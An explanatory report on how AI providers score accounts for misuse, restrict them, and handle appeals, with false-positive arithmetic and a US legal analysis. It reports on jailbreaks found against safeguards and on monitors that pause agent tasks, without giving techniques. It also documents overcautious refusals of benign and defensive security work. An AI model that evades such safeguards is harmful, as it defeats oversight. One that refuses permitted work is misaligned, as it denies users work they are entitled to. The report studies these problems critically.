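# Due process for account-level misuse risk scores at AI providers

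## How AI providers score accounts for misuse, and what a score does

A misuse risk score is an AI provider's estimate, given as a number or a tier, of how likely someone is to use an account for serious harm. The main providers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which make large language models, and Google and Microsoft, which also sell other companies' models through their cloud services. All four scan exchanges between users and models for signs of abuse. A flag is one automated finding that a message or conversation may be harmful, and the provider builds the score from an account's flags over time. Providers judge accounts as well as single messages because some harmful projects become visible only as a pattern across many conversations. A restriction is anything the provider does to an account because of its score, from an extra check before each answer to a permanent ban.

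Legitimate work can produce usage patterns that resemble misuse. Penetration testers, who are paid by companies to break into their systems, ask a model for much of the same help as an intruder would, and a virologist's questions overlap with those of someone planning a biological attack. An innocent account that a provider flags or restricts is a false positive. Its owner may lose a tool they use for work, sometimes without learning why.

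In law, due process means the procedures that protect people from mistaken or arbitrary decisions, such as a duty to give reasons or to hear an objection. Credit reporting, lending, airline watchlists and European data protection all have rules of this kind for people harmed by a rating or listing. AI account holders who want to know what happens after their account is flagged must rely mostly on help pages and technical documentation.

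### From flag to restriction at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, describes the whole sequence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, describes the same steps in nearly the same words, so the process predates Astra.

OpenAI first scans conversations with a fast classifier, a program that sorts text by category, to check whether they concern cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If one does, a second, slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A match at the first stage therefore indicates only the topic of the conversation and nothing about the user. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is composing an answer, and these can hold the answer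 back while a separate check runs. The cyber safeguards OpenAI introduced in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that this can create friction for benign users.

OpenAI then looks at the account rather than the conversation. When an account reaches a risk threshold that OpenAI has defined for one of the two fields, the company may pass it on for deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". OpenAI does not promise that a person will look at the account before a restriction starts, and it does not list the cases in which one will. It writes of "a variety of signals" about an account's overall potential for misuse, and of accounts "assessed as higher risk". OpenAI does not call this rating a score, but it functions as one because it sorts accounts by threshold.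 OpenAI publishes neither the thresholds nor the weight of each signal. The card's chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that attackers could use.

Activity can count against an account even if it doesn't break the rules. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit malicious activity, but the company may also act against dual-use work, which can serve both defence and attack, when it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Its examples are repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to search for software flaws at scale, and, in biology, repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy rules out. In appeals over such cases, users will seldom deny having sent the messages. They will dispute what the messages were for, and the provider may have no evidence of that except the messages themselves.

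The last step is choosing an action. OpenAI also leaves this open, saying that its thresholds and practices vary between products and "will continue to evolve over time".

### The restrictions, in order of severity

OpenAI reserves suspension and bans for "higher-concern cases" but does not otherwise rank its measures. They appear below in order of their effect on the user.

1. **Extra checks on every request.** A high volume of recent requests that look risky can lead OpenAI to run an additional automated check on everything the account sends to certain models, including requests that have nothing to do with cybersecurity or biology. Each answer arrives late or, if it fails the check, not at all. The measure can follow the account across products, so that work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, slows down ChatGPT as well. It is temporary, though fresh flags extend it. OpenAI tells users that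 seeing the message does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

2. **More monitoring.** For users it considers high risk, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring systems take in. The service itself does not change.

3. **A stricter refusal boundary.** OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious setting, which it applies to accounts assessed as higher risk. Under it the model declines most of the dual-use cyber work that it would do for anyone else. A similar setting exists for biology.

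4. **Loss of cyber or biology capabilities.** OpenAI can withdraw the most advanced capabilities in either field and leave the rest of the account alone. It may also prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users wider use of sensitive capabilities.

5. **Suspension.** The user cannot use the account, or a particular model, for a time.

6. **A ban.** The user loses the account for good.

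OpenAI need not apply these measures in order, since it chooses among them "depending on the surface and circumstances". The order is also only a rough guide to how much each measure harms the user. A translator could work for years under the stricter refusal boundary without noticing it, while the same boundary would make the model nearly useless for a security consultant's work.

The stricter boundary is the clearest candidate for a silent restriction, one the user is not told about. OpenAI's release-week post *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card both explain that the setting exists and whom it affects, but neither mentions a message to the account holder. Because models refuse requests for many reasons, a user who meets a refusal can't tell whether everyone would have met it or whether it results from the account's rating, and so has no reason to appeal.

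Some interruptions are unrelated to a score. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for steps the user never asked for, and it can pause or end the task. OpenAI also warns in the same post that its systems may stop legitimate work "that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity". If a message doesn't identify the system that triggered it, the user can't tell whether the model or the user is under suspicion.

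### How one user can cost an organisation its access

Much of the traffic that reaches a model comes through an API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their own products. Thousands of people may use such a product, and all their requests arrive under the developer's single account, so a score for that account covers all of them together.

According to its guide for developers, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If a firm runs a homework app for ten thousand pupils and one of them keeps asking for help with dangerous chemistry, all ten thousand could lose the service about a week after the warning.

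OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code the developer sends to show which end user a request came from without naming the person. The developer usually makes it by hashing an email address or user number, which scrambles it so that nobody can read the original directly from the code. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. When a developer uses them, OpenAI can delay or block one user without affecting the others.

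OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes different procedures for cutting off organisations and individual users. If an organisation sends no user identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access once its traffic crosses a threshold. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, "after human review and warnings". That phrase appears only in the description of the individual case. Whether a person reviews the case before access is cut off may therefore depend on whether the developer chose to send identifiers, a decision the end user neither made nor knows about.

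When OpenAI blocks an individual user over cybersecurity, the loss of access is temporary, and the organisation can ask for it to be restored before a seven-day period ends. The general guide, which currently applies individual blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry activity, is much harsher. After a "high confidence policy violation", OpenAI blocks the identifier from all its models and says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so an appeal cannot restore access. OpenAI also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts with them.

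It is also up to the developer to tell the end user. OpenAI lets developers route warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to their own support staff. It could hardly write to the person directly, because it holds only a scrambled code and no address. The end user therefore deals with a developer who did not make the judgment, because the company that made it does not know who they are.

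### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its process in less detail. It warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and for API customers it ties these warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations, for breaches of its terms of service, and for sign-ups from countries it does not serve. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members then lose access to that organisation's workspace even if their own accounts are in good standing.

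Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes three sets of rules, depending on the model. For ordinary Google models, classifiers look for abuse, and if they find something suspicious, Google may keep the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have staff read them. For the one model it lists as a Frontier Model, a version of Gemini 4 with looser cyber limits, Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. "Advanced AI" covers powerful models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs everything sent to these models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's maker run automated investigations on the logs, so two companies may judge the same customer. Google publishes no score or tier. It says staff may contact the customer for clarification, and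 that recurring or severe abuse, or failure to address the problem, may lead to suspension or termination.

Microsoft discloses the most about what goes into a score. In the July 2025 text of its monitoring rules for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft says that algorithms "detect and score indicators of potential abuse" in a customer's usage. The score depends on the frequency and severity of harmful content, the trend and urgency of the pattern, and signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. If the model's confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may read the material and confirm or correct the finding. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse above a threshold, it emails the customer, who typically has a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the case is severe or recurring.

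Microsoft also gives companies that build on Azure a dashboard listing their own potentially abusive end users, each with an "abuse score" between 0 and 1 and a line showing whether the score is rising or falling. Microsoft advises these companies to combine the score with other information and check whether the user really is abusive before slowing down or suspending the account. The advice is sound, but nothing in the description of the tool requires companies to follow it. Because Microsoft computes the score and another company acts on it, the person rated may not know that Microsoft is involved.

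Large customers can be exempt from human review of their prompts. A company with a separate master agreement with Google Cloud is exempt by default, at least for Google's own models. Microsoft offers "modified abuse monitoring", which removes human review, but only to customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. These exemptions protect confidentiality, which a hospital or a law firm has good reason to want. But a reviewer who might invade a customer's privacy might also notice that a flag is wrong, and Microsoft cautions that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

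### What a restricted user can do today

Each provider has a way to submit complaints, which depends on the restriction. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its emails about warnings and deactivations, and people who cannot open the email can use a web form. It asks people appealing a deactivation for their user and organisation numbers and any relevant context about how they used the service.

| Provider | Restriction | What the user can do | Limits |
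|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extra checks, or a blocked answer | Write to support with the exact message, the time, the request number and a redacted description of the task | The thumbs-down button sends feedback but does not lift the checks at once |
| OpenAI | Temporary loss of API access over cyber activity | Contact support | Useful only before the seven days run out |
| OpenAI | Account warning or deactivation | Use the appeal link or the web form | Users who got no email must go through the help centre |
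| OpenAI | Blocked safety identifier | Nothing at OpenAI | OpenAI cannot currently reverse the block |
| Anthropic | Warning | Email the company with details of the situation | |
| Anthropic | Ban | Log in to the banned account and fill in an appeal form | Anthropic warns of slow replies |
| Anthropic | Hold on an organisation | Click "Request a review" | |
| Google Cloud | Suspension or termination | Answer if Google asks for clarification | The monitoring rules name no appeal form |
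| Microsoft | Finding of abuse | Explain or remedy the conduct after the email | Severe or recurring cases may get no such chance |

In practice the routes can be harder to find than the table suggests. In May 2026, Le (2026) reported in *Azure AI Foundry*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that Azure had warned of suspicious activity after a small batch of requests and then refused to deploy any model for several days. The error message contained only an instruction to contact support. Three days after he posted, a Microsoft moderator explained that the block on his resource was a deliberate abuse-detection measure, that no setting would lift it, and that he should appeal with his subscription details and a short description of his usage. He had expected the block to clear by itself and did not want to pay for a support request.

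Other complaints on company forums concern what happens after an appeal. A software developer in Kazakhstan wrote, in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, that OpenAI shut down his organisation on 30 March 2026 without naming the rule he had broken, then refused his appeal in under a day and ruled out another. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* that he had expected his account back within 72 hours of appealing and was still waiting after more than 90. These reports are one-sided, and people who win their appeals quickly have little reason to post. But they show that a written appeal process can fail when users aren't told what they are accused of, or when the company faces no consequences for missing a promised deadline.

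OpenAI addresses false positives through trusted access programmes. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can protect or harm, and says it expanded the programmes for that reason. Its cyber programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, and OpenAI may still refuse them. OpenAI runs a parallel programme for vetted organisations in the life sciences. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for Claude.

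Approval can greatly increase the share of requests a model completes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. But OpenAI does not currently offer customers the combination of Astra and Daybreak Blue that it tested. Blue members get Astra with its standard refusals, and only Red members get the looser ones. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so a freelance researcher whom Astra keeps refusing may have no programme to join that would help with that model.

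Trusted access is a poor substitute for an appeal. It is meant to give qualified people more than ordinary users get, while somebody with a mistaken score wants the ordinary service back and may have no professional credentials to show. OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations" when it decides on applications. It does not say whether these include an account's past flags, but if they do, the disputed score could count against the applicant again.

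### Notice, access, contestation and expiry

Four rights would answer most of these difficulties, and each does a separate job.

**Notice** means the provider tells the person that it has restricted the account, what the restriction does, the grounds for it, and where to object. An unexplained error message is not notice, because it shows the effect of the decision without disclosing the decision itself. When an end user uses the provider's service through a developer, notice reaches the user only if the developer passes it on.

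**Access** means that the person can see the material behind the score: which conversations the system flagged, what kind of suspected harm it flagged them for, and what tier the account is in. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, subject to limits that depend on the violation, but an export provides access only if it shows which chats counted toward the score and why. Some evidence must stay secret, since a full explanation could show attackers how the detection works. The usual compromise is a summary of reasons, which gives the grounds for a decision but leaves out the secret evidence.

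**Contestation** means that the person affected can dispute a flag or the conclusion drawn from it, add facts the provider lacked, such as a contract to test the system in question, and get a fresh decision. It requires human review by someone with the information, time and authority to change the result, which excludes an employee who can only read out the outcome. Redress is the broader term for a procedure that corrects a wrong decision.

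**Expiry** means that old flags stop counting after a set time, and that a restriction ends unless new conduct justifies renewing it. The other three rights only help users who learn of the decision and have the energy to pursue it. Expiry also helps users who are restricted without being told, blame the model and never complain.

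## Estimating how many flagged accounts are innocent

The value of these rights depends partly on how often providers restrict the wrong people. If almost every restricted account belonged to an attacker, an appeal procedure would mostly give attackers a second chance. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some relevant figures, but they are easy to misread because a classifier with a very low error rate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

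### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

A hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, and people are using 5,000 of them for serious harm. A classifier scans every account and flags 90% of the misused ones (its recall) and 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 4,500 misused accounts and about 100,000 of the 99,995,000 innocent accounts. Of the roughly 104,500 flagged accounts, only about 4% are misused. This percentage is the classifier's precision.

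People often mistake the false positive rate for the chance that a flagged person is innocent. Here the false positive rate is one in a thousand, while the chance that a flagged person is innocent is 96%. If *m* is the share of accounts engaged in misuse, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (*m* × *r*) / (*m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

The numerator is the number of misusers the classifier catches, and the denominator adds the innocent people it flags. When misuse is rare, the result depends mainly on how *m* compares with *f*. In the example, one account in 20,000 is misusing the service, and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000, so false flags outnumber all misusers, caught or not, by twenty to one.

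Suppose the provider reviews every flagged account and upholds 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 4,275 misusers and about 2,000 innocent people. The share of flags that are correct rises from about 4% to 68%, but nearly one in three of the remaining accounts still belongs to an innocent person. The provider would also clear 225 misusers, in addition to the 500 the classifier missed. At ten minutes per account, the 104,500 reviews would take about ten people a full working year.

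The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Flags correct before review | Flags correct after review | Innocent accounts left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 68% | 2,000 |
| 500 misusers instead of 5,000 | 0.4% | 18% | 2,000 |
| 50,000 misusers instead of 5,000 | 31% | 96% | 2,000 |
| Classifier catches every misuser | 5% | 70% | 2,000 |
| Classifier flags 0.01% of innocent accounts | 31% | 96% | 200 |
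| Review upholds 20% of false flags | 4% | 18% | 20,000 |

Even perfect recall would barely reduce the share of flagged accounts that are innocent. That share depends heavily on the number of misusers, which a provider can't observe because it knows only about the ones it has caught. A provider that guessed 5,000 misusers when there were 500 would believe that most of its restrictions were correct when more than four in five were wrong.

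A flag that is right 4% of the time is still useful because it raises the chance that an account is misusing the service from one in 20,000 to about one in 23. That is a good reason to look more closely, and perhaps to withhold an answer that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a poor reason to close the account.

### From flagged conversations to flagged accounts

The example treats each account as a single judgment, but real scores build up from flagged conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, and a typical user has 200 conversations in six months. About 18% of innocent users will then have at least one flag. If the provider acts only on accounts with three or more flags, it will wrongly act on about 0.1% of innocent users, which is the false positive rate in the example. This is an advantage of judging accounts over judging single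 messages, since the threshold excludes most innocent users who were flagged by chance.

Requiring three flags in six months before restricting an account protects innocent users only if the classifier's errors are random. A virologist's legitimate questions may look like misuse every week. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of her conversations, she has a better than 99% chance of collecting three flags in that time. Her flags, about ten in all, repeat the same mistake, even though they look like mounting evidence. Members of a small profession can therefore be almost certain to face restriction even when the average error rate is 0.1%.

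### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI publishes recall figures for the monitors that scan conversations. For GPT-5.6, it reported that the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in its tests and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the monitors to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use.

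Recall may therefore be higher on blatant misuse, but it may be much lower against people who adapt to the monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined the GPT-5.6 safeguards. In every round, often after only hours of work, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on many tasks. OpenAI worked to close the reported gaps, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

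OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards gives recall figures but no false positive rate, so readers can't work out from it how many flags are correct. The figures also describe individual test examples, while a restriction applies to an account. They date from July, and OpenAI has since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, is a better starting point for current numbers.

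The closest figure to a false positive rate comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, along with 4.7% of the benign ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and 1%, respectively.

The 4.7% figure is not a suitable value for *f* in the formula, because most account holders never ask about advanced biology and one refusal need not lead to a restriction. SecureBio's test also counts "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering. Still, the comparison shows why a provider should publish both numbers together, because the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% looks like pure progress when reported alone.

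There is less evidence on who is most at risk of being flagged by mistake. OpenAI warned that its Astra safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks by agents, which are models that work through a job on their own. OpenAI tested Astra on cyber red-teaming tasks, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Astra completed 7.4% of them under standard safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue.

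Those refusals mostly reflect OpenAI's policy on dual-use work, so they are not all classifier errors. But they suggest that security professionals run into the safeguards far more often than other users. None of these figures shows how many security workers or biologists have had their accounts restricted by mistake. To find out, a provider would have to break down its restrictions by occupation, as well as by language and country.

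### Why Anthropic's appeal figures don't give the error rate

Anthropic publishes ban statistics every six months on its Transparency Hub. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

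| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

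For three periods, about 3% to 4% of appeals succeeded. Then the rate tripled, while the number of bans grew almost eightfold. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. More mistaken bans or more lenient reviewers could have caused the jump. Some appeal decisions may also concern bans from an earlier period, so the columns may not describe the same people.

Neither 3% nor 10.6% is the share of bans that were wrong, and that share is hard to estimate mainly because so few people appeal. If every ban overturned in early 2026 was a mistake and every other ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If people who did not appeal were innocent at the same rate that appeals succeeded, the total would be about 1.2 million. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer. People who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, which supports the lower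 estimate, but innocent people may also not appeal because they never saw the form or opened an account with a competitor instead, which would support the higher one.

The counts also mix different reasons for a ban. In the edition covering early 2025, Anthropic (2025) described enforcement only for violations of its usage policy. In the next edition, Anthropic (2026) added its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. A traveller banned for signing up in an unsupported country may have a good appeal, but that appeal doesn't show whether Anthropic can recognise a bioweapons project. Because the wording changed, the later totals may also include bans that the earlier ones left out, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. Anthropic publishes separate EU figures for some features of Claude.ai, but it does so to meet a different legal duty.

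An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, either. The Safeguards team designs Anthropic's detection systems, and Anthropic says the same team can investigate a disputed ban. If the classifier flags a penetration tester's conversation as an attack, a reviewer who reads the same messages and has the same idea of what an attack looks like may make the same mistake. In the last row of the first table, review upholds 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, which leaves ten times as many innocent people restricted. Many of them will lose their appeals if the next reviewer thinks the same way.

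Finally, these statistics cover only bans. Users under a silent restriction have nothing to appeal, so a provider could restrict thousands of innocent people without any of them appearing in its appeal figures.

### Measuring the error with a random audit

A provider can get a much better estimate by investigating restricted accounts chosen at random, whether or not their owners complained. In the imaginary service, 6,275 accounts remain after the review. If auditors examine 400 of them and find 128 innocent, the provider can estimate that 32% of the whole group is innocent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A sample of 400 would be almost as precise for 11.4 million bans, because the margin depends far more on sample size than on group size. Unlike the formula, this method doesn't require the number of misusers on the service, which nobody knows.

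The hard part is deciding who is innocent. Auditors who see only the flagged messages will tend to repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, so they need the account's wider history and permission to ask the owner for context. They should not know what the first reviewer decided. Including some unrestricted accounts would also help, because auditors then couldn't assume that every account owner had done something wrong. Two people should judge each case separately, and the provider should publish how often they disagree.

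Some cases will remain unclear, and the provider should count them separately. If the auditors find 110 of the 400 accounts innocent and can't decide about another 60, the true share of innocent accounts in the sample is between 27.5% and 42.5%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than counting every unclear case as misuse.

The auditors also need a written definition of innocence. A penetration tester may break a provider's rule against chaining exploits while working with her client's full permission. She did break the rule, but the flag overstates the risk of serious harm. A better classifier would not help her, though a different rule or a place in a trusted access programme might. If the auditors report such cases separately, the provider can see whether to fix the classifier, the rule or the access programme.

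A single sample of all restrictions would hide differences between types of restriction and groups of users. Region bans and misuse bans need separate samples, and small groups such as virologists need a larger share of the sample than their share of accounts, or the auditors will see very few of them. Silent restrictions are harder to audit because asking the user for context would reveal that the account is under suspicion. The provider must either accept a weaker audit based on its own records or tell the sampled users that it restricted their accounts.

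Random audits are much less useful for finding misusers who escaped detection. In the example, 725 misusers remain among almost 100 million unrestricted accounts, or about one in 138,000, so auditors could read several hundred thousand accounts and find only two or three. To measure recall, providers will still need test sets like OpenAI's, despite their limits.

The provider cannot directly check how often it misjudges large customers that are exempt from human review unless they agree to be audited.

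## Checking which procedural duties US law already imposes

A US provider that audits its restrictions or hears appeals usually does so by choice. The Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, but it does not impose that duty on private companies. Lawyers call this limit the state action doctrine. Anthropic can therefore close an account without a hearing unless a contract or a statute requires one.

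The Constitution binds some of the providers' customers. A state university, for example, is part of the government, so it has to act constitutionally if it suspends a student's AI account because of an abuse score from Microsoft. To have a due process claim, the student would still need to show that losing the account took away liberty or property in the legal sense. Microsoft would have no constitutional duty to the student, even though it computed the score.

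### When the government is behind a restriction

The government is legally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the government's own; approval alone is not enough. The Supreme Court held this in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), where Medicaid patients in New York nursing homes wanted hearings before the homes moved them to a lower level of care. The patients lost, even though the state regulated the homes and paid for the care. An ordinary misuse ban also fails the test, because the provider writes the policy, sets the threshold and picks the restriction.

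An export order in June 2026 came much closer. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let selected US organisations return to Mythos on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30.

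For foreign users, the order appears to meet the *Blum* test. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued the United States. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion says that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". American users have a harder case, since the order did not mention them and Anthropic chose to cut them off. They could argue that Anthropic had no other way to comply that evening, but that argument would have been weaker if the order had stayed in place long enough for Anthropic to build a nationality check.

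Even a user who proved state action might not be entitled to a personal hearing. Courts generally require hearings for decisions about particular people, but this order applied to a whole class without judging anyone's conduct. For example, a Canadian programmer could not have avoided the order by proving a clean record.

Legion's suit instead argues, among other things, that the department exceeded its statutory powers. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), gives some support to that argument. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access. Affected customers also had trouble checking the order's legal basis. The department does not publish such letters, according to Just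 Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) deals with government pressure that stops short of a formal order. The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten a company with government action to punish or suppress someone's speech. The June order was plainly coercive, so a claim under *Vullo* would depend on the order's purpose. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply-chain risk. If the order were proved to be retaliation for Anthropic's views, the company would have the most direct claim and its customers a weaker one.

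*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to prove informal pressure. Two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them because they could not link particular officials to particular removals or show that the harm was likely to recur. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, which made the link harder to prove. Legion can point to a written order, but the withdrawal of the controls weakens any request for an injunction, which has to prevent future harm. If a provider bans a user after informal pressure from an agency, the ban may continue, but the user would struggle to prove that the agency caused it because the provider can say that its own policy required it.

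That second situation may become more common. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to "scale up our government collaboration" after the controls ended. The company will give federal authorities early access to its models and wants companies to share a scale for rating jailbreaks. Under *Blum*, misuse bans remain private despite this sort of voluntary cooperation, but they would not if an agency told Anthropic which accounts to close and penalized it for refusing.

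### What the provider has promised

For most users, the first place to look is the contract. If a provider's terms of service promise a warning or an appeal, failing to give one is a breach. But terms that give the provider broad grounds for termination can also defeat a claim. OpenAI's help page on deactivations lists using its services "in ways that could cause harm to others" as a breach of its terms. A misuse risk score estimates that potential for harm, so an innocent user may have to argue about what could have happened as well as what did.

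OpenAI's promises on the same page are vague. It says it gives warnings for "certain policy violations" without listing them, and that it will answer appeals as promptly as possible. It is more precise about age checks in Italy, where customers have 60 days to complete one before OpenAI disables the account. A fixed notice period is therefore practical, at least where waiting carries little risk.

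American courts also read a duty of good faith into contracts, which can stop a company from using its discretion dishonestly, but they seldom let that duty override an express right to terminate. If the terms include an arbitration clause, which federal law generally requires courts to enforce, the user may have to take the dispute to a private arbitrator. A class-action waiver would also prevent users with the same complaint from sharing the cost of a case. Few people would pursue a claim alone over a $20 subscription, even if they lost work worth far more along with the account. Someone who reaches a model through another company's product may have no contract with the provider.

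### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, may also act on a broken promise. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The FTC can act on statements outside the contract, including those on a help page. It could easily bring a deception case against a company that advertised human review of every ban and then let software decide.

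Silent restrictions are harder to classify. A subscriber who pays for a model and gets a more restricted version without being told could claim that the provider misled him by omission. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the stricter setting in its system card, although few subscribers read system cards. An unfairness claim avoids that dispute, but the FTC would have to weigh the subscriber's loss against the benefit of not alerting an attacker. Most false positives involve no attacker to alert, so a provider that hasn't measured its error rate would struggle to defend the practice with numbers.

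In 2025 the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* asked whether platforms that restricted users notified them, explained the decision, offered a meaningful appeal and decided it within a reasonable time. Its definition of a platform includes "other internet services", which is broad enough to cover a chatbot. But the inquiry concerns restrictions that platforms impose because of a user's speech or affiliations. A provider would say it restricts suspected attackers for what they are trying to do, while a novelist flagged for a plot about nerve gas might think they were restricted for their speech.

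The inquiry may lead to a test case. Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026) reported in August that the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible suit over YouTube's account suspensions. The suit would claim that YouTube misled users about what they could post. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." On that theory, a provider could avoid liability by promising less. The free speech group FIRE objects that the government cannot escape the First Amendment by calling editorial decisions unfair trade practices. That objection is weaker against a claim that a platform falsely promised an appeal than against a rule about which users it must keep.

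Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute. They can complain to the agency, or use state consumer protection laws where those allow private claims.

### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado has a statute with most of the rights a restricted user would want, but it doesn't cover account restrictions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's 2024 AI act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). When an automated system materially influences a covered decision against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can ask to see and correct the data and request meaningful human review.

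The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) applies these duties only to decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. Access to an AI model is not on the list. The statute can therefore regulate a bank that uses Claude to reject a loan application, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to close the bank's account. A freelancer who lost clients after a ban might argue that the ban related to her employment. That argument would be difficult because the introduced bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), defined employment by the relationship between employer and employee.

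Security exemptions could matter in a closer case. If a lender used Microsoft's abuse score to lock a customer out of an app she uses to apply for credit, the decision would affect her access to a financial service. But the bill as introduced excluded content moderation, fraud prevention and activities related to cybersecurity technologies. The lender might fit a hacking score into one of those exclusions, but a score for suspected biological misuse would fit less easily.

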